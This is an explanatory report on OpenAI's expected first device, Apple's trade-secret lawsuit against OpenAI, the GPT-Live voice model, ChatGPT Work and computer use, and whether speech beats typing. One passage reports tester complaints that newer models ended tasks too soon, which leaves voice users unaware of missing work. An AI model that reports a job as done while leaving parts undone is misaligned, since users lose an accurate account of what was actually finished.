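OpenAI's first device will probably go on sale in 2027. The company has told a court that it will not ship one before the end of February that year, and as of early December 2026 there were no reports that it had shown one in public. Apple's lawsuit could delay the device, but Apple has asked for limits on how OpenAI uses certain information and has not expressly asked the court to ban a product.

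### Unveiling and shipping

Much of the confusion about 2026 comes from mixing up when a company unveils a product and when it ships the product to customers. Months can pass between the two. Apple unveiled the first iPhone in January 2007, for example, and began selling it at the end of June. News stories often use "launch" for either event.

| Date of statement | Who made it | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
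| May 2025 | Altman, to OpenAI's staff | Shipping | Late 2026, as a hope |
| November 2025 | Ive, in a joint interview with Altman | Release | In less than two years |
| January 2026 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief | Unveiling | Second half of 2026 |
| February 2026 | Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, under oath | Shipping | Not before the end of February 2027 |
| February 2026 | The Information's sources | Release of the speaker | Early 2027 |
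| July 2026 | Brockman, to Stern | Not specified | "Soon" |

Lehane said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that OpenAI was on track to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He did not confirm that it would go on sale in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品* (2026), which relays a story from Axios. The verb in Sina's headline, *fabu*, can mean either "announce" or "release", and Sina published the item on 30 June, more than five months after Lehane's remark. A reader could therefore easily mistake it for a new plan to sell a device within months.

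Welinder's statement is the firmest because he made it under oath in a lawsuit over the io name. But he gave only an earliest date, so OpenAI could ship much later without contradicting him. He also had a reason to choose a cautious date, because the startup suing OpenAI wanted a quick court order and a product a year away made the matter look less urgent.

Other reports from 2026 agree with him. According to MacRumors, The Information reported in February that the speaker would arrive in early 2027. In August, after the Stern interview, *Ein KI-Gerät für den Alltag* (Arianna, 2026) still gave a date of 2027.

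### What could Brockman have meant by "soon"?

Stern asked whether the devices would come out in 2026, and Brockman told her to expect them soon. If he meant that customers would have one by the end of the year, he contradicted a colleague's sworn statement from five months earlier. OpenAI could have sped up its plans in the meantime, but there is no sign of that in the August reports.

He may have meant an unveiling. OpenAI could then show the speaker in late 2026 and ship it the next year, which would fit both Lehane's statement and Welinder's. Or he may have meant shipping in the first half of 2027. A wait of seven months or more could seem short to an executive whose company had been working on hardware since 2023.

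None of these readings of "soon" fits the whole family. Brockman used the plural "them", but Tom's Guide puts mass production of the glasses in 2028 at the earliest. "Soon" makes sense for the speaker and perhaps one other product.

By early December, the press had not reported an unveiling of the speaker or any other io device. The period Lehane gave for an unveiling had less than four weeks left. An unveiling early in 2027 would be slightly late but could still leave time to ship in the spring.

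### The iyO case and the name "io"

Welinder gave his date in a trademark lawsuit brought by the earpiece startup iyO. A trademark protects a name so that buyers can tell who made a product. iyO argues that people would confuse its name with io, which sounds the same and which OpenAI planned to use in a closely related business.

The federal court for the Northern District of California agreed that iyO was likely to win on this point. In April 2026, it granted a preliminary injunction. MacTech (2026) reports that the order bars OpenAI, Altman, Ive and io from using "io" for their hardware while the lawsuit continues.

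The order barred OpenAI from using the name "io" but probably did not delay the device. Welinder had already told the court in February that OpenAI would not use "io" for its devices. A forced name change can delay a product if its boxes and advertisements are ready, but OpenAI had about a year before the earliest shipping date.

However, on 13 March 2026, iyO expanded the case beyond the dispute over a name, adding claims that OpenAI, io and Tang Tan had stolen its trade secrets. If iyO can prove those claims, it could seek the same kinds of orders as Apple.

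### What Apple alleges

Apple filed its own case on 10 July 2026 against OpenAI, io, Tan and an engineer named Chang Liu. It accuses all of them of taking trade secrets, and accuses Tan and Liu of breaking the agreements they had signed as Apple employees.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot easily work it out. Its owner must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Examples include a recipe, the terms of a supplier's contract or a record of which battery designs failed. The protection is narrower than a patent's, because anyone may use the same information if they discover it independently or work it out by taking apart a product they bought. The law forbids acquiring the information by improper means, such as theft or persuading someone to break a promise of secrecy. It also forbids people from using or disclosing information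 they know was obtained this way.

In its complaint, Apple (2026) claims secrets in many areas, including circuit design, metal finishing, testing and supply contracts. Some are what it calls "negative know-how", or knowledge of approaches its engineers tried and rejected. A competitor with that knowledge could skip months of failed experiments, and nobody could tell from the finished device.

The most detailed allegations concern Liu, who worked on the iPhone's electronics for eight years and left for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop and discovered in February that a login bug still let him into Apple's file storage. He wrote "LOL" to a colleague still at Apple. Over the next several weeks, while employed by OpenAI, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation on how Apple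 makes and tests its main circuit boards. Apple also alleges that he told the colleague which secret material to study before her interview at OpenAI.

Tan had worked at Apple for 24 years. According to the complaint, he used an internal Apple code name to ask a job candidate about an unannounced product, and told candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". The parts included batteries and circuit boards. One candidate wrote that he hadn't known people could take those out of the office. Apple also alleges that Tan and his colleagues gave recruits who had not yet resigned an internal Apple document about its security checks on departing employees.

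In the allegation most closely tied to an actual product, Apple says that OpenAI or io had one of Apple's partners perform a secret, multi-step metal-finishing process for them, and misled the partner into thinking that Apple had agreed. Apple does not name the object that the partner finished, but Bloomberg's sources describe the first OpenAI device as a metal doughnut, so Apple's lawyers have an obvious reason to examine its surface.

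Much of the hiring is lawful. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, but Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that California allows people to leave for a competitor. He thought OpenAI would have a problem if employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

Apple has better evidence that its information was taken than that OpenAI used it. The evidence is largely messages and records from Apple's own laptops and servers, and Apple admits that it can see almost nothing of what happened inside OpenAI. Use matters more for the launch date, because if Liu downloaded a file that no OpenAI engineer relied on, he may still be liable, but OpenAI would have nothing to remove from its speaker.

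### How OpenAI answered

Brockman declined to discuss the lawsuit in detail when Stern asked about it, less than three weeks after Apple filed it. On 3 August, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction and faster access to OpenAI's documents, arguing that it would suffer irreparable harm without an order. Within hours, OpenAI published a rebuttal with emails and private messages attached, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).

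In that rebuttal, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI denies having or wanting any of Apple's trade secrets. It says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

The emails concern a smaller dispute. Apple said in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns in February 2026 and never received a response. OpenAI says Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed the wrong person after confusing two surnames. The correspondence supports only part of that account. On 23 February, Gross wrote to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, about former Apple employees who had kept confidential information. Thirteen minutes later, he sent Chang another email thanking him for a phone call they had never had. Chang complained to Apple that Gross was lying. Gross apologized the next day and explained that he had meant the second email for a former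 Apple employee, who had called him.

By Gross's account, then, his original message went to the right person. OpenAI did respond, but only to ask who Gross was. OpenAI also writes that Apple said it was "resolving any issues", but Gross used those words in the email to describe the former employee's offer to cooperate. OpenAI's claim that Apple did not raise the specific allegations is better supported, because there is no mention of Liu's downloads or Tan's interviews in the published emails.

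The private messages are more helpful to OpenAI. In some, Apple employees asked Liu for help after he had left. One colleague spent days copying files from Liu's personal iCloud account with his permission, then asked him technical questions in February and March, which he answered. Another Apple employee, added to the conversation in March, called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed. Apple must prove it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, and these exchanges suggest some of its staff were careless. But they do not explain why Liu would have downloaded dozens of files for himself, or what he wrote to the colleague he was recruiting.

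On 6 August, OpenAI published a motion asking the judge, Edward Davila, to dismiss the case, arguing that its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct was "at least equally plausible" as Apple's. MacRumors (2026) reports that Apple used this phrase against OpenAI in its reply. Apple argued that, under the precedents that bind courts in California, a case goes forward when each side has a plausible explanation, because deciding between them requires evidence.

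### What happened in October 2026?

Apple made faster progress in October. On the 13th, Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a shortened schedule and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reports that he also gave Apple access to testimony from OpenAI employees, but not to everything it had requested. Apple now has a way to look for the evidence of use that its complaint mostly lacks.

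At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's proprietary information. To grant one, a judge must normally find that the party asking for it will probably win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. The remark was therefore bad news for OpenAI, but it was not a finding that OpenAI had put Apple's secrets into a product.

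He was less receptive to Apple's proposal to inspect every device and data store that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, answered that Apple would inspect only a small number of people, saying OpenAI had only a few bad apples, not 400. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report of the hearing, also quotes an October filing in which OpenAI used Brockman's phrase in its legal defense, saying it was "developing a new family of devices designed for the AI era".

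According to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026), OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to make forensic images of devices belonging to 14 employees. A forensic image is an exact copy of a device's storage, which can include traces of deleted files. Investigators can use it to find out whether someone opened an Apple document, copied it or sent it to a colleague.

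AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) says in its full headline that OpenAI "seemingly admits" to having the secrets. That inference is weak, since a company can promise not to use something it denies having. OpenAI had also made a similar promise before. In July, Apple offered to drop its injunction request if OpenAI accepted five conditions, and 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI accepted three: to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, to halt any ongoing use or disclosure, and to preserve evidence. The two sides could not agree on forensic inspections or a search of OpenAI's systems, so the real concession in October was the 14 devices.

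A few hours before the hearing, OpenAI told the court that a former employee, who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and then back, had sent more than a hundred highly confidential files to personal accounts. The files allegedly contained images of unreleased hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI also said this person had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for the claims and that OpenAI was trying to distract from its own employees' conduct.

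Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims. Counterclaims would enlarge the case and could give both companies a reason to settle. OpenAI's description of the files, if accurate, also suggests that at least one device was far enough along to have manufacturing data and suppliers.

On 28 October, Davila set the trial for 19 July 2027. According to Mendes (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit now has an official trial date*, Davila had proposed that date two weeks earlier and asked the companies to agree on a schedule leading up to it. AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) reported the date on 29 October. Press reports up to early December do not make clear whether Davila later granted the injunction, and they describe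 no order stopping OpenAI from releasing a device.

### Which court orders could delay a device?

The trial will begin nearly five months after the earliest date OpenAI said it might ship, so only a court order made before the trial could delay a launch in the spring of 2027.

The injunction Apple requested in its complaint would forbid OpenAI to possess, use or disclose Apple's trade secrets and require it to return any copies. OpenAI could still sell a speaker that did not depend on those secrets. If the speaker did depend on them, the delay would depend on which part was affected. If the metal body needed Apple's finishing process, OpenAI would have to choose another finish, find a factory to apply it and test the result, but it could keep the electronics and software. A circuit board based on Apple's designs would be harder to replace, because a new board can affect battery life, the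 heat inside the case and radio signals.

Negative know-how, or knowledge of what didn't work, is the hardest to remedy because an engineer who has read about Apple's failed experiments can't forget them, and there is no component to remove from the device. A judge might instead order the company to move that engineer to other work. That happened in 2017, after Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused Uber of using files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken. The judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from its work on laser sensors, but let Uber's self-driving program continue.

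A similar order against Tan would hurt OpenAI badly, since he runs its hardware group. Apple did not request one in its complaint, and federal trade secret law makes such orders difficult to get. Under that law, judges cannot stop someone from taking a job. They can attach conditions to the job only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because of what the person knows.

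A ban on selling the speaker is also possible, but less likely. Apple has asked in general terms for an order "to prevent the actual or threatened misappropriation" of its secrets. If Apple's lawyers find proof in OpenAI's documents that the device contains a secret, they could argue that every sale is a further misuse. They would then have to persuade Davila that stopping the whole product was fairer than making OpenAI replace one part or pay for it. In exceptional cases, the law lets a judge allow continued use of a secret in return for a royalty.

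The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks the case could significantly hinder OpenAI's attempt to earn money from hardware in the near term. Apple might achieve that if it proves everything, but such disputes often end earlier. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) cites two that settled, Waymo's case against Uber and Apple's own case against the chip startup Rivos. Uber gave Waymo equity and promised not to use Waymo's confidential technology. Rivos agreed to a forensic examination of its systems so that Apple could recover its information. OpenAI has now accepted a similar arrangement for 14 employees.

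The lawsuit could also slow OpenAI down even if the court never issues an order. Tan and his engineers may have to spend days preparing testimony while trying to finish a product. According to Apple's complaint, OpenAI has arranged for Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, to handle production, and for Luxshare and Goertek, which also supply Apple, to provide components. Any of these companies might hesitate over an unusual request from OpenAI if it thought it could lose Apple's business by agreeing.

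## What would a Jarvis-like ChatGPT do, and how much of it works already?

In the Iron Man films, Jarvis talks with his owner, Tony Stark, in any room of the house, knows his habits, runs his machines and warns him of trouble before he asks. A ChatGPT like Jarvis would need five abilities. By December 2026, ChatGPT could converse naturally most of the time and had three others in part, but it did not yet take important steps on its own initiative.

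| Ability | ChatGPT in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | Listens while it talks and handles most interruptions, but sometimes cuts in | Working |
| Constant availability | Runs on phones, computers and the web, but the user has to open a voice session | Partial |
| Knowledge of the user | Draws on saved memories and connected accounts, but knows little about the user's surroundings | Partial |
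| Control of other machines | Operates ordinary software, but is unreliable on long jobs | Partial |
| Acting unasked | Suggests work and runs tasks that the user has set up, but leaves important steps to the user | Absent |

### What Brockman showed Stern

Brockman demonstrated several of these abilities together during the Stern interview. He turned on voice in the ChatGPT desktop app, which had access to a mailbox containing travel plans. According to 智东西, he asked ChatGPT to look up his upcoming trips and check that no meetings clashed and that the whole schedule made sense.

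ChatGPT described a trip to Toronto for something called Project Gold. Brockman would leave that night, have recordings, team meetings and dinners until Saturday, and return on Sunday morning. He said ChatGPT could also make a small website, and it told him a page about the trip was open in his browser.

This would save someone a few minutes of searching and copying, but it was an easy test. ChatGPT only had to read messages and make a page, so a mistake would have done no harm. OpenAI had probably prepared the mailbox, without the canceled flights and duplicate invitations of a real inbox. In the Chinese translation, the spoken reply lists the events but does not mention whether any clashed, so it is unclear how well ChatGPT found clashes, which was the most useful part of the job.

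Stern had to tell her own ChatGPT to keep quiet while they talked to the one on the computer. An always-on speaker would have a similar problem.

### How GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time

ChatGPT's first voice feature passed every request through three models. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. Each step added a delay, and the transcript left out the speaker's tone and pacing. OpenAI's next version, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within a single model. It was faster, but it still had to wait for its turn to speak.

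A small model called a turn detector estimated when the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that this never worked well, because an early estimate made the assistant cut the user off and a late one made the reply feel slow. Someone who said "Book a table on Friday for..." and stopped to count the guests might get an answer to half a sentence.

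GPT-Live doesn't need a turn detector because it is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can therefore consider what the user has said as well as how long the silence has lasted. A user who pauses after "for...", for example, probably has more to say. The user can also say "no, Saturday" while the model is talking, and it can adjust its response.

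While the user talks, GPT-Live also makes short sounds such as "mhmm", which linguists call backchannels. When Stern asked whether a computer needed to sound so human, Brockman said people depend on such signals. Without them, a speaker can feel as if no one is listening, lose their train of thought and not know whether the other person has understood. On the phone, for instance, people soon ask whether a silent listener is still there.

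However, an "mhmm" is easy to produce and does not prove that the listener has followed. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges it in two stages. The model must first make a brief sound without taking over the conversation, and then say something that fits, such as a relevant question.

Backchannels are one of eight actions they test. A full-duplex system also has to wait, ignore irrelevant speech, take its turn, stop when the user interrupts, keep talking when the user only murmurs agreement, resume after an interruption, and interrupt for a good reason, such as a danger on the road. The 14 models they tested, which included OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-2.1 but not GPT-Live, did some of these much better than others and were often weak at following up.

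### How does it answer hard questions without going silent?

GPT-Live handles the conversation and passes difficult requests to a stronger model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch in July. Axios reports that OpenAI's earlier voice models could not hand off requests this way, and executives acknowledged that this had limited what users could get from them.

Suppose a user asks whether their flight has changed. OpenAI's server opened a session with the stronger model and loaded the conversation so far when the voice session began, so the stronger model can start at once. It searches for the flight while GPT-Live tells the user it is checking. If the user then asks about the weather in Toronto, GPT-Live can talk with them about that until the flight information arrives.

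Speech and background work run on separate paths, so a slow website delays only the answer that depends on it. But Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model can't cover for long waits. Small talk can fill a few seconds, but a half-hour job has to run in the background and deliver its result later.

They also describe how GPT-Live handles conversations that grow to contain more text and sound than the model can process. While the original voice model keeps talking, the system prepares a second copy with a shortened record of the conversation, then switches to it without a gap. A Jarvis that people talk to throughout the day would need something like this.

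Keeping the two models separate also lets OpenAI improve the assistant's reasoning without replacing its voice. On 10 September, OpenAI opened the voice model to other developers, who can pair it with GPT-6 Astra or another company's model (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Yelp uses the voice model to answer phone calls to restaurants. Brockman may have had this release partly in mind when he said in New York that the API for other companies' devices was at an early stage.

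### How natural is the conversation?

The most detailed independent test of GPT-Live is mostly favorable. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) played the same recorded speech to seven voice systems, and GPT-Live had the best overall timing score, 86%. It started its reply at a suitable moment in 29 of 30 cases and coped with 28 of 30 interruptions. It was less good at waiting, and spoke during seven of 30 mid-sentence pauses that each lasted a second and a half. It gave suitable backchannels (brief listener responses such as "mm-hm") in 12 of 20 longer stretches of speech.

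But a slow connection had inflated GPT-Live's timing score. When the researchers used the server's own clock to remove a delay of about 1.5 seconds, the score fell to 56%. The model had started speaking in 28 of the 30 pauses, and it often began its answer just before the user had finished. The delay had shifted many of those early starts to a better moment. GPT-Live may therefore interrupt people more often when their connection is faster.

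The test may also exaggerate the problem. The researchers had told GPT-Live to correct the user's grammar on request, which may have made it more likely to speak, and some of what it said in the pauses was about commas. But they used clear, synthetic English voices with no background noise, which are easier to handle than someone talking in a kitchen with the radio on.

GPT-Live did worst at adjusting its own voice. It whispered on request in only 2 of 10 cases and never lowered its volume when the user whispered. If a parent quietly asked for a reminder beside a sleeping baby, it would understand the request but might answer loudly enough to wake the baby.

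Its answers were fairly reliable. It passed 34 of 50 spoken tasks. Ten of its failures were in an exercise that required it to correct a grammar mistake within a third of a second, which no system passed. In conversations of more than twenty turns, 44 of its 52 answers to test questions were consistent with what had been said earlier. Some of the questions were traps, such as asking which store to go to when the user had never named one.

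OpenAI's own results are consistent with this. The company reports that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, a test of pauses, turns and interruptions. It also reports that GPT-Live-1 paired with Astra ranks first on Tau3, a test in which a voice agent handles customer-service requests for airlines, shops and phone companies.

A voice assistant can sound good and still fail at most everyday tasks. *DuplexWorld* (2026), published in August, tested five voice systems on such tasks. GPT-Realtime-2.1 and its smaller version had the best sound quality, but they completed 43% and 19% of the tasks, respectively. Grok Voice completed the most, at 49%. The researchers did not test GPT-Live, which would probably do better with Astra behind it.

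### How ChatGPT Work and Codex carry out tasks

ChatGPT Work, the agent behind Brockman's demonstration, came out on 9 July 2026 and uses the same technology as Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says the agent can break a large project into steps and work on it for hours, producing documents, spreadsheets, slides or websites. It can reach the user's information and software in two ways.

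A plugin connects ChatGPT directly to a service, such as Gmail, Slack or a calendar. For example, ChatGPT can then request all messages from an airline since Monday, and the service returns them. This is quick and exact, but somebody has to build a plugin for each service.

Computer use lets a model operate a program without a plugin. At each step, the model gets a picture of the screen and chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing a date. It could, for example, fill in a form in an old booking program that runs only on one office computer. Codex gained this ability in April 2026, at first on Macs. Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026) reports that it could work in the background, and OpenAI claimed that it would not disturb whatever the user was doing.

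A job that someone starts on the web or a phone runs in the cloud, so it continues when they shut their laptop. The desktop app can also use files and programs on the user's own computer, but that computer has to stay on.

Brockman told Stern that software engineers now walk around with their laptops open so their agents can keep working, and she said she did the same. He thought this was backwards. He expects everything to run in the cloud, with the laptop as one of several machines that connect to it. Closing the laptop would then cut the agent off from the files on it, but the rest of the work would continue.

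A Jarvis-like assistant would need this change, because it can't be constantly available if it stops when a laptop goes to sleep. In July the change was incomplete. People could start a job on their phone and continue it on the web, but cloud conversations did not appear in the desktop app's Work area, and work started in that area stayed on the computer.

### Why did the merger of ChatGPT and Codex confuse people?

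On the day it launched ChatGPT Work, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app and renamed the old ChatGPT app ChatGPT Classic. The new app had separate areas for Chat, Work and Codex, so people had to choose one before they could ask for anything. A request such as "What have I got on tomorrow?" could belong in either Chat or Work.

OpenAI tried to explain where each version of ChatGPT Work ran and which conversations would appear in each app. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, quoted the explanation the next day and described the company as "trying (unsuccessfully) to clarify ChatGPT Work".

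Brockman admitted to Stern that the desktop app was rather messy, but called this a transitional stage. He wants "zero tabs", with no separate areas to choose from, and said Work might become part of the main ChatGPT by the end of 2026. OpenAI still seemed some way from that in mid-November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes ChatGPT Work and Codex as separate places where subscribers could use the new models.

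Tabs are a minor nuisance on a screen but a serious problem for a voice assistant, because people would have to tell a speaker to switch to Work before asking it to move a meeting. The software has to recognize from the request whether the person wants an answer, an action or a piece of code. Brockman similarly said that more capable software needs a simpler interface, and that this is one reason voice matters.

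Usage grew despite the confusion. 智东西 reports that Codex went from 5 million weekly users to 10 million within two weeks of the merger. But Forlini attributes the 10 million figure to the merged product, so part of the increase may come from counting a broader group of users.

Brockman also dislikes the term "super app", which usually means a single app that does many things, as China's WeChat does with chat, bills and taxis. He told Stern he rather regretted that the term had caught on, because OpenAI was building something much larger than an app. He compared the desktop app to the tip of an iceberg that includes the Codex system, voice, a web browser and control of the computer. The comparison fits his plan for a single assistant on every device, but it also makes an awkward merger sound more deliberate.

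### Is computer use a "universal connector"?

In September, Brockman made a larger claim for computer use, saying it gave OpenAI something close to a universal connector. For the past two years, he said, developers had to build a connector for each piece of software that an AI was to use, and many programs had no API to connect to. 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, a Chinese report of his interview with Stratechery, translates this argument. Stratechery published the interview on September 4, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, but had recorded it before the announcement.

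He has a good case if "universal" refers to access, because an AI that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard can at least try almost any program made for people. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes this as Astra's practical appeal for businesses, which no longer need a dedicated integration for every application. But an AI that can open a program can't necessarily finish a job in it, and test results are much better for simple actions than for long tasks.

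| Test | What the AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Find the right item on a screen | GPT-6 Astra: 92.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Carry out long jobs on a computer | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6%, counting partial credit |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do professional work with many steps | GPT-6 Astra: 59.3%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 5.2 points higher |
| AutomationBench | Complete professional tasks automatically | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% |

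*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person about 1.6 hours each. In one, the AI has to claim expenses through an old website. It must follow a written guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes the task.

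Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the AI earns partial credit for each one it passes. A claim that was correct except for the amount would score well, but the employer would still reject it. In June, the best model earned 54.8% of the credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Astra's 72.6% in September is also a partial-credit score, from the tasks that work without internet access, so it probably completed a much smaller share of them.

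The models XLANG Lab tested in June could click and type well enough, but they failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes progress on several of these weaknesses. Astra keeps track of earlier instructions when the user adds new ones, and asks a question when the answer could change the result. In Codex, it can continue with other parts of the job while it waits for a reply, but it doesn't make important decisions until it gets one. It needed about 40 minutes for each OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. On AutomationBench, it more than doubled Sol's score of 18.1% but still failed more than half of the test.

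OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with further improvements to computer use. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Lower costs matter for a personal assistant because working in the background all day takes far more computing power than answering a few questions.

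Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that some early testers complained that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops, ended tasks too soon and gave confusing replies. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but agreed that the experience could be better. Ending a task too soon is a particular problem for a voice assistant, because a user who only hears that the job is done can't see what is missing.

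Brockman told Stratechery that companies still needed ways to limit what agents that use computers can do, supervise them and keep track of their actions.

### What would ChatGPT do without being asked?

Brockman gave Stern two examples of a more independent ChatGPT, and he presented both as things to come. In one, a person wakes up to find that their agent has already been working. It asks whether to approve a budget, what they think of a project and whether it should start on a plan. Over coffee, they answer "approve" or "don't approve" to each item. Brockman thought this would turn everybody into a manager.

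Parts of that morning already exist. OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything*, which describes the April update, says Codex can suggest how to start the working day without being asked. It might find comments in a Google document that need a reply, look up the background in Slack, and list the most urgent items first. The Scheduled Tasks feature in ChatGPT Work can run a job every morning or in response to an event, such as a new email. Users can decide when it must stop and ask for approval.

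With these features, a manager could have ChatGPT read new expense claims overnight and prepare a recommendation on each. But the manager has to think of the job, connect the right accounts and set the rules, whereas the agent Brockman describes would notice what needed doing and start.

In his other, more ambitious example, a ChatGPT that knew which band someone liked might find out that the band was playing in their city, see that tickets were available and try to get the best seats. It could even pay for them if the user trusted it enough and had given it the authority.

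Scheduled Tasks could handle a simpler version, in which a fan asks ChatGPT to check the band's website every morning and report any new concerts. The fan has already chosen the band and will decide whether to buy. To buy tickets unasked, ChatGPT would have to know much more, including whether the fan is free that evening, how much they would pay and whether they would want to take someone along. Some of this may be in a calendar or an old conversation, but much of it may not be written down anywhere. If ChatGPT guessed wrong, the fan could lose a few hundred dollars, rather than the few seconds wasted by a bad suggestion.

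## Will people talk to computers instead of typing?

People will probably speak many of their longer requests to computers. But they will still want to read long answers, and they will keep typing when they need exact wording or are around other people. Brockman expects a bigger change than this, and OpenAI's device plans partly depend on it.

### Brockman's argument

Brockman repeated to Stern his New York complaint that people have to adjust to machines, and added that long hours at a computer can cause carpal tunnel syndrome. The Next Web quotes him as saying that talking is "a far more natural way to interact with a machine". He expects people to talk rather than type for the "vast majority" of tasks, according to The Verge.

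He also argued that speech is faster than typing, at least about four times as fast in 智东西's translation. He prefers to speak when he has something long to explain, but still types quick messages. This exception matters because much of what people type is short, such as a search, a reply or a file name.

### How much faster is speech?

Brockman's figure is about right for an ordinary person typing on a phone, but too high for a good typist at a keyboard.

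In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2017), Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues had 48 university students copy short phrases on an iPhone. Half the students worked in English and half in Mandarin, and each typed 50 phrases and spoke 50. The English speakers averaged 153 words a minute by speech, including time spent fixing mistakes, and 52 by typing. Speeds were lower in Mandarin, but speech was again almost three times as fast as typing.

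The speakers spent only 8.5% of their entry time correcting mistakes, though slightly more errors remained in the finished text than when they typed (0.55% against 0.35% in English). Kneifel, Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022), in *Speech Recognition Versus Typing*, also found that speech was faster and typing more accurate. However, the students in Ruan's study made most of their corrections on the phone's keyboard, which someone using a device without a screen would not have.

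These students were also fast typists. In a study of more than 37,000 people, those who typed on a phone with two thumbs averaged about 38 words a minute, according to Aalto University's *Smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards*. Speech at 153 words a minute is four times as fast.

The speed gap between speaking and typing is smaller on physical keyboards. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports that 168,960 volunteers averaged 52 words a minute. The fastest tenth typed more than 78, so speech would be less than twice as fast for them. The volunteers came from a website for typing tests and courses, and may not be typical. But programmers are an important audience for ChatGPT Voice on the desktop, and many of them probably type fast and so have less to gain from speaking.

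Copying a phrase is also easier than thinking of one. In *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020), 28 people saw sets of three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and made up a sentence about each set. Sentences took an average of 21 seconds by speech and 29 seconds by typing, so speech took 29% less time.

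The participants took 11 seconds to start speaking and 5 to start typing, because they had to plan the whole sentence before they spoke. Once they began, they spoke much faster than they typed. Of the 28 participants, 27 preferred speech for copying text, but for composing it, 14 preferred typing and 12 preferred speech.

Their sentences averaged 58 characters, about the length of a quick message. Correcting one misheard name can easily use up the eight seconds saved by speaking, so Brockman's exception for short messages is sensible. Neither experiment tested requests of a hundred words or more, where he expects speech to help most.

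### What happens with a long request and a long answer?

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a family trip. The request is 150 words long and includes dates, a budget and a cousin who won't fly. The answer is 300 words long.

The speaking and typing rates in the table come from the studies above. The rates for reading or hearing the answer come from Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?*, which combines 190 studies covering 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average and read aloud at 183. The table uses the reading-aloud rate as an estimate of how fast the assistant speaks.

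| Step | Words per minute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Type the request on a phone | 38 | 3 min 57 s |
| Type the request on a keyboard | 52 | 2 min 53 s |
| Speak the request | 153 | 59 s |
| Read the answer | 238 | 1 min 16 s |
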